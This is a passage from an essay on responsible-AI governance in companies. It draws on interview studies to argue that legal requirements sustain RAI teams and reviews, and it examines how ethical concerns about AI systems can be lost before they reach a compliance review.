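Companies can easily cut RAI work that no law requires. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lost their jobs in layoffs, some before the study and some after their interviews. One said that such teams' work "really can be wiped out overnight". But when the law requires the work, a company that dismisses the only person doing it has to find somebody else. The dedicated teams at these technology firms existed because of laws that were in force or on the way. Many interviewees hoped for more regulation, including some who disliked what compliance had done to their work.

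Deng and colleagues conclude from their review that even anticipated regulation can push companies to build their RAI capacity, and they recommend that policymakers use this. The effect may depend on whether companies believe the law will take effect on schedule. If the insurer had hired someone in 2025 to prepare for August 2026, its finance director could reasonably have asked in July 2026 whether that person was needed before December 2027. Nobody seems to have counted how many budgets the delay affected.

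Compulsory checks also reach systems that voluntary ones would miss. Without a rule, the ethics staff at the technology firms often worked with whichever product teams would let them in, usually teams with a personal interest in fairness and time to spare. Those teams may well have needed help the least. A data scientist who insists that a project raises no RAI concerns will never volunteer it for review, however good the review's methods are.

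Compulsory reviews can change how product teams work as well as what they record. At the firms with established release procedures, ethics staff used the review documents to decide what a product team had to fix before launch and what could wait. Some senior leaders read the documents closely, asking how the team had chosen its evaluation criteria and whether it had picked only flattering data. Interviewees said product teams also began to think about possible harms earlier because they knew a review was coming. These accounts are some evidence that formal reviews do more than produce paperwork, though Ahlawat and colleagues did not measure how much safer the products became.

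A law can also remove obstacles, such as the limits finance practitioners face when collecting demographic data. One of the July changes listed in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) is a broader legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. An RAI lead could cite it to a privacy officer who wants to delete the data needed for a bias test.

In the strongest examples of compliance that changes things, a rule makes someone look at results. A bank's validator has to compare predicted defaults with actual ones, and complete documentation can't make up for a model that fails. Local Law 144 requires a measurement but no response to it. If it also required employers to explain any ratio below 0.8 in writing, or to show how they had tried to raise it, the same audit would give an RAI lead an argument for changing the tool. Deng and colleagues likewise want regulators to focus more on substantive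 accountability and less on whether companies followed a procedure.

In *Trust and Transparency in AI*, seven of the 15 interviewees thought that fines and orders to stop were at least somewhat useful. Five of those seven also worried that fines were too low or not effective enough. These views are consistent, because a fine can work in principle but still be smaller than the profit from breaking the rules.

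### Concerns that never reach the form

In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) question whether companies have sound principles and fail to carry them out, as both critics and defenders of compliance tend to assume. They interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI for fighting human trafficking, in law enforcement, commercial firms, research and survivor support. This setting is not typical of an ordinary company, but almost everyone involved wants to reduce exploitation, so a lack of good intentions can't explain why they reached such different decisions.

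The researchers found that a concern could disappear at four points. A person might never see it as an ethical problem. They might see it but decide something else mattered more. They might want to act but lack the time, money or authority, or believe it was somebody else's job. Or they might build it into the system in a form that was too narrow or didn't last.

Two people could both tick a box marked "privacy considered" and still treat privacy very differently. One investigator cared about the GDPR only as a duty to protect data already in hand, and was willing to exploit any data that might reveal trafficking. Someone who ran a chatbot for possible victims worried that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder. That chatbot has no accounts, doesn't record IP addresses and includes a quick-exit button.

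The investigator also had a procedure for responsible AI: label, audit and validate the data. Do-Ngoc and Carmel regard these steps as real safeguards, but ones that address only whether the output is reliable. The procedure doesn't cover whether anyone should have collected the data. The insurer could make the same mistake by checking that its assistant reads medical details accurately, even though a property claim doesn't need them.

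More training or stricter enforcement would help with only some of these losses. If reviewers don't recognise a problem, the company needs to involve people with different experience, perhaps including those the system affects. If reviewers recognise it but are overruled, the company should record who made the decision and why. If they agree there is a problem but can't act, they need time and authority, and a legal duty can help most in this case.

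The researchers relied on interviews and did not observe the systems in use or speak to survivors. But they found decisions that an ordinary compliance review would probably miss. One team building a screening tool for workers considered adding photographs to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff wanted them, but the team decided that the photographs could put workers in danger and left them out. Unless someone had written down the reason, an auditor who later inspected the tool would see no sign of that decision.
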